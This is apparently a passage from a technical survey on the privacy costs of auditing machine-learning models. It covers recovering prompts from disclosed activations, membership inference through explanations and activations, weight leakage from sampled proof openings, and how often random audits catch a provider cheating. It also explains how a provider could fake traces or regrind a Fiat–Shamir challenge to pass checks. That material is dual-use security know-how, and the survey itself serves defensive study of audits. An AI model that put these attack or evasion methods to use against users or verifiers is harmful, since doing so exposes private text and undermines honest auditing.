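The attack rarely recovered long random strings, such as Bitcoin addresses, in full, though it usually got most of their characters right. It works only if the decoder shares the target's architecture. When Dai and colleagues attacked Bloom with a decoder built like Mistral or Qwen, the decoder's perplexity on the personal details rose from 17 to more than 7,000, which made it useless.

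### How many disclosures an attacker needs

Extracting a weight matrix takes thousands of activation vectors, so a cap on queries can at least slow it down. But inversion needs only one disclosure of a conversation's activations to recover its text. Even if a provider allows an auditor only one query a year, that query still exposes the text it covers. A lower cap only reduces the number of conversations at risk.

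A query cap could still slow down an attacker who has to collect examples from a closed model before a decoder will work. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) compares reconstructions after one, four and eight times a base number of queries. At four times the base, one passage about a music video came back almost complete, with errors mainly in capital letters, punctuation and word endings. Dong and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 examples, which suggests how low a cap would have to be. A cap would do nothing against an attacker who can practise on a public version of the model, as Dai and colleagues did.

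If repeated disclosures reveal the weights of the early layers, the attacker can use them to search for the text behind any later disclosure from those layers, or behind earlier ones the attacker kept. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that companies that store or send activations are in effect handling users' exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties for activations as for prompts.

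### Showing fewer layers, tokens or coordinates

A provider might hope to protect the text by disclosing only part of the trace. One layer can be enough for an attacker, so it matters which layer the provider chooses. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, using 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens:

| Disclosed layer | Attack | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
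| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56.0 | 4.0% |

The last layer probably looks fairly safe only because of a weakness in the attack. An earlier method that used only the model's replies scored 75.9 on the same prompts. The model computes its replies from the last layer's activations, so those activations must contain at least as much information about the prompt as the replies do. In GPT-2 Small, Słowikowski and Majewski recovered nearly all their short prompts from the last layer, and SIPIT recovered all 100 of the prompts they tried it on. Nikolaou and colleagues found that SIPIT took only slightly longer on deep layers than on early ones.

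A provider can protect later text by disclosing activations only from earlier tokens. Each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so activations from the first 100 tokens contain nothing about what comes after them. A provider could therefore disclose activations from a system prompt it is willing to share without revealing any of the user's message that follows. This approach usually can't protect a hidden prompt, because hidden prompts tend to come first and activations at any later position may contain information about them.

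*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs the meaning of a whole prompt from a single late position's vector of 2,048 numbers. Recovering the exact text is harder. The injectivity theorem implies that the last position's vector identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to find the prompt from that vector alone. Token-by-token search also stalls when positions are missing, because each missing position multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the vocabulary.

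Hiding coordinates, the individual numbers in a vector, has little effect until most of them are hidden. Fan and Wang set the smallest values to zero and kept the rest. The table shows what share of the returned tokens were correct on general questions.

| Coordinates set to zero | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 92.9% | 97.4% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| 90% | 27.8% | 45.8% |

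Fan and Wang then designed a defence, PriPert, that zeroes the coordinates chosen to cause the largest errors in the reconstructed text. With half the coordinates zeroed in Qwen3-0.6B, only 37% of the returned tokens were correct. The real protection may be weaker, because the zeros pull this particular attack towards wrong answers. The attack compares vectors by the angle between them, which Fan and Wang argue makes it ignore the zeros, but the angle still depends on the candidate's own values at those coordinates. An attacker who compared only the remaining coordinates would avoid this problem and might recover more.

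### What noise costs

Dong and colleagues also tested random noise, as did Fan and Wang, and both teams found that it damaged the model's output at least as much as it weakened the attack.

Dong and colleagues tested their trained decoder on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They measured the model's quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%. Without any defence, the model scored 65% and the decoder's F1 score was 88.8. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the input embeddings cut the exam score to below 40% but hardly changed the decoder's F1 score. Noise five to ten times as large stopped the attack, but it also reduced the exam score to about chance. They also added noise directly to the disclosed activations, calibrating it to give differential privacy, a formal limit on what the noisy values can reveal. As they increased this noise, the model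 became almost useless before the attack failed.

The search attack, Token Basis Selection, was much more sensitive to this calibrated noise and recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest level. A provider that tested its defence only against search attacks would therefore think the defence much stronger than it is.

In Fan and Wang's tests, the effect of noise depended on the model. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 4. For Qwen3-0.6B, noise with a variance of 0.1 lowered the average rating on general questions from 3.2 to 2.6, but 94.5% of the recovered tokens were still correct. At a variance of 1, the share of correct tokens fell to 3.6% and the rating to 0.5. With the same noise, Falcon3-1B's replies were rated just as low, but 79% of the recovered tokens were correct.

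In these tests, the rest of the model had to work with the noisy activations, so its replies got worse. An auditor receives only a copy of the activations, so the provider can add noise to that copy without changing the user's reply. The noise then makes only the auditor's data less accurate.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. Dong and colleagues found that storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision left the decoder's F1 score almost unchanged, at 88.6. The resulting changes in the activations are evidently too small to hide the text, but an auditor needs to see them to catch a provider that secretly runs a 4-bit model. Noise strong enough to protect the text in a single disclosure would probably hide these changes.

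## What do explanations and activations reveal about training data?

Training leaves traces of the training records in a model's weights, even though the records themselves don't pass through an auditing interface. The model often behaves a little differently on those records than on new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with heart disease, finding out that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

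### Thresholds and error rates

The simplest attack uses the loss, a number that measures how far the model's prediction was from the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the training records and usually does less for new ones. The attacker computes the loss $L(x)$ for a record $x$ and calls it a member of the training data if

$$L(x) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. One way to choose the threshold is to train a separate model, called a shadow model, on similar data. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow model, and can see which threshold best separates them from the rest.

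The true positive rate of such an attack is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A looser threshold raises both. Researchers summarise performance over all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member to the attack than a randomly chosen non-member does. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

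Average accuracy can be a poor measure of an attack, because members are usually rare. Suppose a clinic trained a model on 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents. One attack has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, so its accuracy is 60% on a test set that is half members. Across the whole city, it flags 600 members and 39,600 other people, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are members. Another attack finds only 10% of the members, but its false positive rate is 0.1%. Its accuracy on the same test set is only 55%, but across the city it flags 100 members and 99 other people, so about half of the people it flags are members. Many researchers therefore now report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where guessing would score 0.1%.

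### Gradients and the decision boundary

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that an explanation can take the place of the loss. They studied classifiers, which assign each input one of several labels. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its top two labels score equally. Near the boundary, a small change to the input can change the prediction a lot, so the gradient is large. Training tends to push the boundary away from the training records, which leaves them with smaller gradients.

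A very simple classifier shows the size of the effect. If it computes a probability $p$ by squeezing a weighted sum of the inputs into the range from 0 to 1 with the standard logistic function, then its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = w_i\, p\,(1-p)$$

When the model is 99% sure, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01. When it is 60% sure, the value is 0.24, so every entry of the gradient is about 24 times as large. Shokri and colleagues measured this spread by adding up how far the entries $e_i$ of an explanation lie from their mean $\bar e$:

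$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2$$

They called a record a member if this number fell below a threshold. Unlike an attack that uses the loss, this one doesn't require the record's true label. Adding up the absolute values of the entries worked just as well, and a neural network given the whole explanation did only slightly better.

They tested the attack on six data sets:

| Data | Input features | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gradient attack |
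|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Failed |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Failed |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | Failed |
| Census records | 24 | 85% | 85% | Failed |

The last two failures occurred because those models did about as well on new records as on training records, which left little difference to detect. The photograph models had memorised a great deal, but gradients vary so much from one image to another that they revealed little about membership. In artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradient size and membership when records had 100 features or fewer. The link appeared with 1,000 to 10,000 features, where records are sparse and more of them lie near a boundary.

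Other explanations that work backwards through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, leaked about as much as plain gradients. SmoothGrad and LIME did not leak measurably. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies. Shokri and colleagues regard this as a possible flaw in the explanations, because the altered copies may look nothing like real data and an accurate explanation of a model that has memorised its training records should reflect that. Their evidence on LIME is also thin. LIME is slow, so they tested it on models trained on only 1,000 records, and in that setting the gradient attack failed on the shopping data too.

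Explanations added nothing when the attacker already had the loss. Combining the loss, the prediction and the explanation gave the same result as using the most informative of the three. So for classifiers like these, an explanation matters most when the provider returns a label but withholds the scores.

### Stronger attacks on explanations

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found much more leakage. In that comparison, the attack by Shokri and colleagues was right 71% to 78% of the time on the photographs with 100 classes, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found only 0.3% to 0.6% of the members. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would greatly overestimate the danger of that attack.

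Their own attack trains a shadow model, collects its explanations for members and non-members, and trains a second model to tell the two apart. The second model takes only the explanations as input, not labels or scores. The table gives the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% for five of the methods.

| Explanation | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Traffic signs |
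|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (cover one patch at a time) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 5% | 16% | 44% |
| SHAP | 5% | 12% | 29% |
| LIME | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Anchors (find the parts that settle the prediction) | 45% | 43% | 81% |

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. When Ben Hmida and colleagues drew the shadow model's members and non-members from the same source, the attack found between 0.07% and 0.52% of members. They got the higher figures by taking the non-members from a different source, arguing that a real model's training and test data may also differ. But the attack can then learn to recognise an image's source, and if the final test has the same mismatch, some of its success comes from recognising the source rather than detecting membership. They also reported the best of 20 runs.

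The shadow model's training data was a subset of the target's. When the two datasets had no overlap instead, the true positive rate for LIME on the 10-class photographs fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, though the rate for SHAP hardly changed.

Coarser explanations leaked less. Covering larger patches in Occlusion, or cutting the image into fewer segments for SHAP, makes it harder to see how the model treats a particular record. On the 100-class photographs, tuning SHAP reduced the true positive rate from 11.8% to 0.06%. Coarser explanations carry no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy, and it is unclear how much they would hinder an auditor. Ben Hmida and colleagues count an explanation as useful if it stays stable when the input changes slightly, so an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score.

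### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations answer the question "why this prediction?" with examples from the training data. In one version, the influence of a training record $x$ on the prediction for a query $y$ is the change in the loss when the developer retrains the model without $x$:

$$I_y(x) = L(y;\theta_{-x}) - L(y;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights trained on everything and $\theta_{-x}$ those trained on everything except $x$. The provider returns the few records with the greatest influence, whether positive or negative. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker can submit a record and check whether the provider returns it. If it does, the record was certainly in the training data.

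Shokri and colleagues tried this on simple models trained on about 2,000 records each. When the provider returned five records per query, querying a training record returned that same record for 63% of the diabetic patients, 24% of a set of dog and fish pictures and 21% of census records. Unusual records were often more exposed, but not always. Children under 10 made up 0.2% of the patients, and all of their records were returned, but only 1% of the records of people under 20 in the census data were.

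Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, designed attacks on seven explanation methods and ran them on heart disease and census data. They chose methods whose output includes at least one raw value from the training data, so their results don't extend to gradients. (Their abstract also lists LIME, but the experiments don't include it.) Explanations that return a record's nearest neighbours in the training data let the attacker identify training records with 100% accuracy, because a training record is its own nearest neighbour. The attack on SHAP was also very accurate, but it needed a published plot with a point for every training record, so that the attacker could check whether the target's SHAP scores matched points on it.

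The attack on DiCE takes two rounds of queries. DiCE returns counterfactuals, which are records that resemble the input but received the opposite prediction. Providers can configure it to choose real training records so that the examples are realistic. The attacker asks for counterfactuals to the target record, then for counterfactuals to each record returned. If the target appears in the second set of results, it was in the training data.

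The attack on DiCE explanations distinguished training records from other records with an accuracy above 60%. It can't wrongly flag anyone, because DiCE returns only real training records. On a test set that is half members, 60% accuracy with no false positives means the attacker identified 20% of the members with certainty. The gradient attack had about the same accuracy on the 10-class photographs, but it found at most 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

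A single ICE plot can disclose whole training records. For each record, the plot shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies at a time, with a line for each feature. Every line for a record passes through that record's actual prediction. An attacker can find the one prediction that all the record's lines share, then read off the feature value at that point on each line to reconstruct the record. Müssener and colleagues recovered a large share of the training data this way from a neural network, but none from decision trees, which predicted only 0 or 1 and so produced many identical values. A provider can avoid most of these attacks by returning invented examples, though these are somewhat less realistic.

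### Do activations add anything to output scores?

Language models are harder to attack because they train on so much text that any one document usually has little effect. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks based on model outputs did only slightly better than guessing in recent studies, and it examines activations and attention patterns instead. Activations contain more information than output scores, but it is unclear whether the extra information is related to membership.

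Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Was My Data Used for Training?*, found that it does, by a wide margin. They collected Wikipedia pages, news articles and arXiv papers that appeared after the models' original training. They then trained each model further on part of each collection, which made those texts members, and kept the rest as non-members. Their detector works as follows:

1. Split a text into stretches of 128 tokens and run each through the model.
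2. Record the activations at the last token of the stretch, at every layer.
3. Use labelled examples to train a small network that places members close together and non-members further away.
4. Give each new stretch the label of the nearest known example, and decide the whole text by majority vote.

The table shows AUCs for LLaMA3-8B. The first three attacks use output scores, and the last two use activations.

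| Texts | Loss | Least likely tokens | Comparison with altered copies | Earlier activation probe | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| News | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.988 |
| arXiv | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.994 |

Across seven models, the detector found at least 90% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Once trained, it needs little data. Activations from the last layer alone gave AUCs of about 0.99, as did a short statistical summary of each layer for most models. Running the model at 4-bit precision made almost no difference.

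The comparison somewhat favours the detector, because it learned from 1,500 labelled texts and the attacks on output scores had no such training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs no internal access. It has the model continue the opening of a text and measures how much the result overlaps with the real continuation. This attack matched or beat leading attacks that used hidden states or probabilities, though it was not compared with Tan and colleagues' later method. It worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o.

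### Membership or a difference between the test sets?

A test of membership inference needs texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. Choosing them by date is convenient, and one well-known test set, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia material from before 2017 with material from after 2023. But anyone can separate many of these texts without the model by looking for recent events and names, so an attack can score well without detecting membership. Differences in topic or quality cause the same problem. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025), which detects training text by the neurons it activates, also notes that this date bias makes such methods hard to evaluate.

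Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, measured how much of the apparent success remains when members and non-members are matched. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, and matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on dates and quality. They removed non-members that shared too many 13-word sequences with the training data. To check the matching, they trained a classifier to separate the groups from the text alone. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

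On this test, the best of 18 attacks reached an AUC of only 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. One of the two attacks that tied for best compares the model's confidence in a text with how well a standard file-compression program shrinks it. School mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

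Their attacks used only output scores, so the results don't show how well attacks on activations would perform under the same conditions. But the results do weaken one objection to Tan and colleagues' comparison. The best attack that learned from labelled examples also scored 0.68, which suggests that labels alone wouldn't have made the attacks on output scores much stronger.

Tan and colleagues also tried to avoid this problem. They drew members and non-members from the same sources and the same months, and found no difference between the groups when they tried to separate them without the model. This appears to be good evidence that activations reveal membership.

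Some of their other results are hard to reconcile with that reading. The attack based on the loss did no better than guessing, so the further training had apparently made the models little or no better at predicting those texts. It is surprising, then, that the activations still separated the two groups of texts almost perfectly. The first layer alone gave an AUC of 0.99 on Wikipedia and arXiv texts, but 0.51 on news. That layer has only begun to combine information between tokens, so it seems an odd place to find a memory of particular articles. AUCs stayed above 0.95 after GPT-4o had paraphrased every text. Tan and colleagues conclude that activations respond to meaning more than wording, but the result could be the same if the detector had picked up some other difference between the groups.

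The detector also worked poorly when trained on one collection and tested on another. An auditor would therefore need examples of known members and non-members of the same kind as the disputed text. Tan and colleagues suggest sorting the examples by publication date, which would bring back the bias that their experiments avoided. The labels also have to be accurate. When 20% of them were wrong, AUCs for LLaMA3-8B fell to between 0.81 and 0.86.

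The main experiments used a small amount of further training, in which each text affects the model more than it would among trillions of tokens. Tan and colleagues report that the method also works on the original training data of two models. For now, a provider that has trained a model further on private records should assume that activations can reveal which records it used. The evidence that they can reveal a large model's original training data is weaker.

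### What repeated queries add

An attacker can learn more about a record by also sending altered versions of it. Some sentences have a low loss simply because they are predictable. To correct for this, an attacker can replace a word here and there and subtract the average loss of the altered copies $\tilde x_1, \dots, \tilde x_m$ from the loss of the original:

$$s(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\tilde x_j)$$

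A training example should have an unusually low loss compared with its near copies. In Tan and colleagues' tests, making this comparison raised the AUC from around 0.5 to between 0.62 and 0.75.

Explanations can show the attacker which parts of a record to alter. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe an earlier attack that alters the features an explanation marks as important and measures how the prediction changes. Combined with information about the loss, the attack identified about 4% of training-set members on the 10-class photographs and 16% on the 100-class ones, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The results barely depended on which of seven explanation methods the attacker used, so most of the signal probably came from the model's outputs.

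Repetition helps even more when many records share the same fate. A publisher usually wants to know whether a company trained on a whole book, and can query many passages from it. If members' and non-members' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the errors for different passages are independent, then averaging the scores of $m$ passages changes the AUC to

$$\mathrm{AUC}_m = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_1)\right)$$

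where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attack that scores 0.68 on one passage would reach 0.99 with 25. Real passages from one book have a lot in common, so the gain would be smaller. Averaging also magnifies any difference between the test sets. If a classifier that never sees the model can separate single passages with an AUC of 0.55, which is easy to overlook, it would reach 0.74 with 25 passages.

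An attacker can also test a long list of unrelated records, using one or more queries for each. As with inversion, a cap on queries only reduces the number of people at risk. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, testing a million non-members would also wrongly identify about 1,000 of them as members.

Example-based explanations let attackers find records they didn't know about. Random queries soon stop finding new records, because a few unusual records influence almost everything and are returned repeatedly. Shokri and colleagues sent 1,000 random queries that each returned 10 records, and recovered less than 2% of the dog and fish pictures. They then designed an attack that directs each new query to where the records already found have no influence. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 pictures, using roughly 2,000 queries per picture, or more than 3.5 million in total. The attack can find only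 about as many records as each record has features. The pictures had 2,048 features, but the census and patient records had little more than 100, and the attack recovered less than 5% of them.

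## How much do sampled disclosures leak, and how much cheating do they catch?

An auditor can check whether a provider ran the right model by having the provider reveal a small random part of the execution trace. This keeps each answer short and still gives the auditor some chance of finding any part that is false. Over many audits, the auditor becomes more likely to catch a cheat, but also collects more of the model.

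### The random-path protocol

The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues samples one path through the network for each query:

1. The provider runs the model and sends its output together with a commitment to the trace.
2. The auditor replies with a random number, which fixes the path. The path starts at a random neuron in the output layer.
3. The provider opens that neuron's activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
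4. The auditor recomputes the weighted sum and rejects the output if the result doesn't match the opened activation.
5. The random number picks one of the neurons that fed into the last one, and steps 3 and 4 repeat for it. This continues until the path reaches the input, which the auditor already knows.

A simpler test would check one random neuron. Anchuri and colleagues rejected it because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path passes through every layer and ends at the one set of values the provider can't invent.

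Although the path picks single neurons, the auditor receives complete activation vectors, because step 3 opens every activation that feeds into the chosen neuron. In a fully connected layer, that means the whole previous layer. In the test on Llama-2-7B, the trace consisted of 192 tables of activations, each with 64 rows (one per token) of 4,096 numbers. A proof contains one full row from each table.

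### What the tests found

Anchuri and colleagues first compared two versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One told dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs that both models recognised, and drew 50 random paths for each picture. At each layer, they applied the right model's weights to the other model's activations from the previous layer, and measured how far the result was from the right model's own activation. This gap is the "separation value". Averaged along a path, it was always at least 0.070, even though the two models gave the same answer.

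In a comparison on 25 token sequences, Llama-2-7B and its chat version also differed in every block of layers, with a median gap of about 0.105.

These numbers show that the two models' internals differ, but the auditor measures a different gap. It doesn't have the right model's activations, so it can only compare the activation the provider claims with the one the committed weights produce from the provider's own claimed inputs. A provider that ran the right weights on a different prompt would have large separation values all along the path, yet it would pass every check except the one against the true input. The experiments are therefore good evidence that substitution changes activations throughout the trace, but weaker evidence about how often the protocol catches it.

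Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. In one attack on the Llama chat model, they used gradients to search for activations that would lead to a chosen output. Across about 3.5 million paths, the closest forgery had a separation value of 0.373. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely next tokens and adjusted the earlier activations to fit, and the smallest gap was 0.031. They don't claim that all forgeries fail, and for language models they leave security against a provider that can invent any trace as an open problem.

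The main attraction is speed. The table compares the protocol with zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation, for Llama-2-7B.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Proof size | about 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Time to verify | 12.4 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| What the verifier checks | one neuron per layer | every step |
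| Does it hide the weights? | no | yes |

The 5.8 milliseconds cover the commitment to the trace, and each opening adds 0.007 milliseconds on average. A provider could therefore commit to every reply and open only the few that an auditor picks. But the method is fast because it sends real values instead of a proof about them, so every opening reveals part of the model.

### How many weights the openings expose

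Each neuron has its own row of weights, one for every neuron that feeds into it, and each query opens one random row per layer. In a layer of $N$ neurons, a query misses a given row with probability $1 - 1/N$. After $T$ queries, the auditor has seen an expected fraction

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^T$$

of the rows. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, this gives:

| Random queries | Expected share of rows exposed |
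|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 22% |
| 4,096 | 63% |
| 12,270 | 95% |

Exposure slows because later queries increasingly hit rows the auditor has already seen. Collecting every row takes about 36,000 queries on average. An auditor that could choose its own path would never repeat a row and would need only 4,096 queries. These figures are calculated, as are those below unless they come from a named experiment.

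Counting rows understates the leak, because the openings also contain whole activation vectors from successive layers. An observer can use these input-output pairs to solve for a weight matrix. About 4,096 queries with varied text would give enough equations for a layer with 4,096 inputs, whichever rows the path hit. An attacker would need more in practice, but choosing the path at random still offers much less protection than one would expect from the figure of 36,000.

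Sampling also does little to protect a user whose conversation the auditor picks, because the vectors opened from a single reply may be enough to reconstruct text.

### Sable and the half-way threshold

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works out the same kind of leak for a very different protocol. Sable proves every step of an integer version of a language model, so unlike the random path, it doesn't rely on sampling to catch a false step. But it does sample to check the provider's commitment to the weights, and those samples accumulate.

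In Sable, the provider encodes the weights with a Reed–Solomon code and commits to the encoded values. The code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at many points. Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and 2. They define the line $3 + 2x$, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5, 7 and 9. The provider commits to those four values.

Such a code makes small changes easy to notice. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so a provider that altered either weight would have to change at least three of the four values. But anyone who sees any two of the values can work out the line, and therefore both weights.

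In Sable's case, a column of $2^{23}$ weights (about 8.4 million) becomes $2^{24}$ encoded values, and any half of them determine the whole column. Sable groups the values in fours, which makes $2^{22}$ groups, and each proof opens 153 random groups from every column. By the same reasoning as for rows, the expected fraction that a client has seen after $T$ proofs is very nearly

$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

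This reaches one half when

$$T = \frac{2^{22}\,\ln 2}{153} \approx 19{,}000$$

The client can then recover every weight by solving linear equations. The arithmetic is exact, so there is no rounding error to correct. Every proof samples every column, so the columns reach the threshold at about the same time. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents of computing time, so about $1,200 worth of proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public.

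The figure of 19,000 applies only to Solberg's attack, so it doesn't show that 10,000 proofs would be safe. The attack ignores that Sable's weights are whole numbers between −127 and 127. Such a weight carries about 8 bits of information, while each encoded value carries about 31, so roughly 3,800 proofs already contain enough information to single out the right weights. Finding them would be a very hard search, probably infeasible, but their secrecy would then depend on that difficulty and not on missing information. The calculation also leaves out other values computed from the trace, which Sable's proofs disclose.

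*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) shows that the problem affects any commitment of this type, not just Sable's, if the provider encodes the weights once and keeps opening the same encoding in public. Adding random padding before encoding raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. Mixing fresh random numbers into each proof doesn't help, because the verifier still has to read the original encoded values. Song's own system keeps those values inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees them.

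Sable can also prove several requests together to save work. Solberg warns against doing this for different clients, because the proof opens values from every request in the batch and would leak each client's prompts to the others.

### How much cheating random audits catch

Suppose a provider cheats on a fraction $f$ of its replies, and an auditor checks $k$ replies chosen at random. If each check is reliable, it misses the cheating only when it lands on an honest reply, which happens with probability $1-f$. The chance of catching the provider at least once is therefore

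$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

When the provider cheats on 1% of replies, the auditor needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. If each check opens one random path, those 299 checks also expose about 7% of the rows in a layer with 4,096 neurons. Rarer cheating costs more:

| Share of replies that are false | Checks for 95% detection | Expected share of rows exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 7% |
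| 0.1% | 2,995 | 52% |
| 1 in 4,096 | 12,270 | 95% |

If $D$ is the chance of detection and $E$ is the expected share of rows exposed, then to a close approximation

$$E = 1 - (1-D)^{1/(fN)}$$

The leak is small when $fN$ is large, that is, when the layer is wide and cheating is common. With 4,096 neurons and cheating on 1% of replies, $fN$ is about 41. An auditor looking for a provider that routinely swaps in a cheaper model can therefore expect a small leak.

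A provider that was honest in January may cheat in February, so the auditor has to keep checking. Repeating the 299 checks every month keeps the chance of detection at 95% for each month, but the disclosures accumulate. After a year the auditor would have seen 58% of the rows. After 14 months it would have more than 4,096 pairs of activation vectors for each layer, roughly enough to solve for the whole matrix.

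### When a check is not reliable

The formula assumes that checking a false reply always reveals the fraud. If a check reveals it only with probability $r$, then $fr$ replaces $f$. At $r = 50\%$, the 299 checks become 598, and the exposure rises from 7% to 14%.

For a provider that swaps the whole model, the experiments of Anchuri and colleagues suggest that $r$ is high. It is very low for a provider that changes a single activation and computes everything after it correctly from the altered value. Only the check on that one neuron would fail, and a random path visits it with probability $1/N$. After $T$ queries, the chance of detection is

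$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^T$$

which is also the formula for the share of rows exposed. The two match because the auditor notices the change exactly when it opens that neuron's row. A 95% chance of detection therefore comes with 95% expected exposure, and no number of queries improves the ratio.

Anchuri and colleagues suggest checking several paths per query, which raises the chance of detecting cheating in each reply but raises the exposure by the same amount. They also suggest favouring the layers or neurons where tampering has the most effect. That could catch more cheating per opening, but it would expose the weights of those neurons soonest.

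*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) gives a larger example of low reliability. Its protocol divides the computation into chunks, commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks, and then proves the arithmetic inside a random few. For Llama-2-70B, the provider always proved the first and last of 163 chunks, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of finding it. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of finding it, and 160 for a 95% chance. If only 1% of replies contained such a fault, a 95% chance would take about 16,000 audits.

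More false chunks are easier to find. If $b$ of $M$ chunks are false and the auditor samples $s$ of them, the chance of hitting at least one is

$$1 - \binom{M-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{M}{s}$$

With eight false chunks and a sample of 20, this is about 66%. A provider has to skip a lot of work to save much computing, which usually leaves many false chunks, but it may need very few to change a single answer.

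Lim and Yong also point out a way to overcount audits. To save time, their system can prove 12 customers' requests together, with one random sample for the whole batch. The batch counts as one audit, so entering 12 in the formula would overstate the chance of catching the provider cheating.

A low chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Let $a$ be the chance that the auditor checks a reply, $p$ the chance that the check finds the fraud, $F$ the penalty and $g$ the provider's gain. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if

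$$a\,p\,F > g$$

With $p = 3/161$, the penalty must be about 54 times the gain to deter cheating even if the auditor checks every reply, and 537 times if it checks one in ten. A regulator or a large customer might be able to enforce a penalty of that size. A higher penalty also reduces the number of openings needed, so it is one of the few ways to strengthen deterrence without revealing more of the model.

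### Why the commitment must come first

If the provider knew the path before committing to the trace, it could fake the trace with almost no computation and still pass every check along the path. It could run a model that needs less compute, or make up the activations, and then correct only the activation of the path's neuron in each layer. It would compute that activation with the right weights from the values it had claimed for the previous layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with nearly 17 million to compute the whole layer.

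The provider therefore has to commit to the whole trace before anyone draws the path. It also has to do this for every reply, or it could run the advertised model only for auditors. Liu tested this kind of substitution with 17 other models, some of them trained further to imitate the advertised model's internal features. All 17 passed when the verifier asked for evidence after the reply, but the verifier caught them all when the provider had to commit before the request. A provider could still answer users from a substitute and run the advertised model just to produce the commitment. In Liu's test this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would gain almost nothing.

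### Who should choose the sample

The provider shouldn't be able to choose which parts to open, or have much influence over the random number that selects them. A common method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, computes this number by hashing the provider's own commitment, so nobody has to wait for the auditor and anyone can check the result later. But the provider can commit to a false trace, compute which parts it would have to open, and, if the sample includes the false part, change the commitment slightly and try again.

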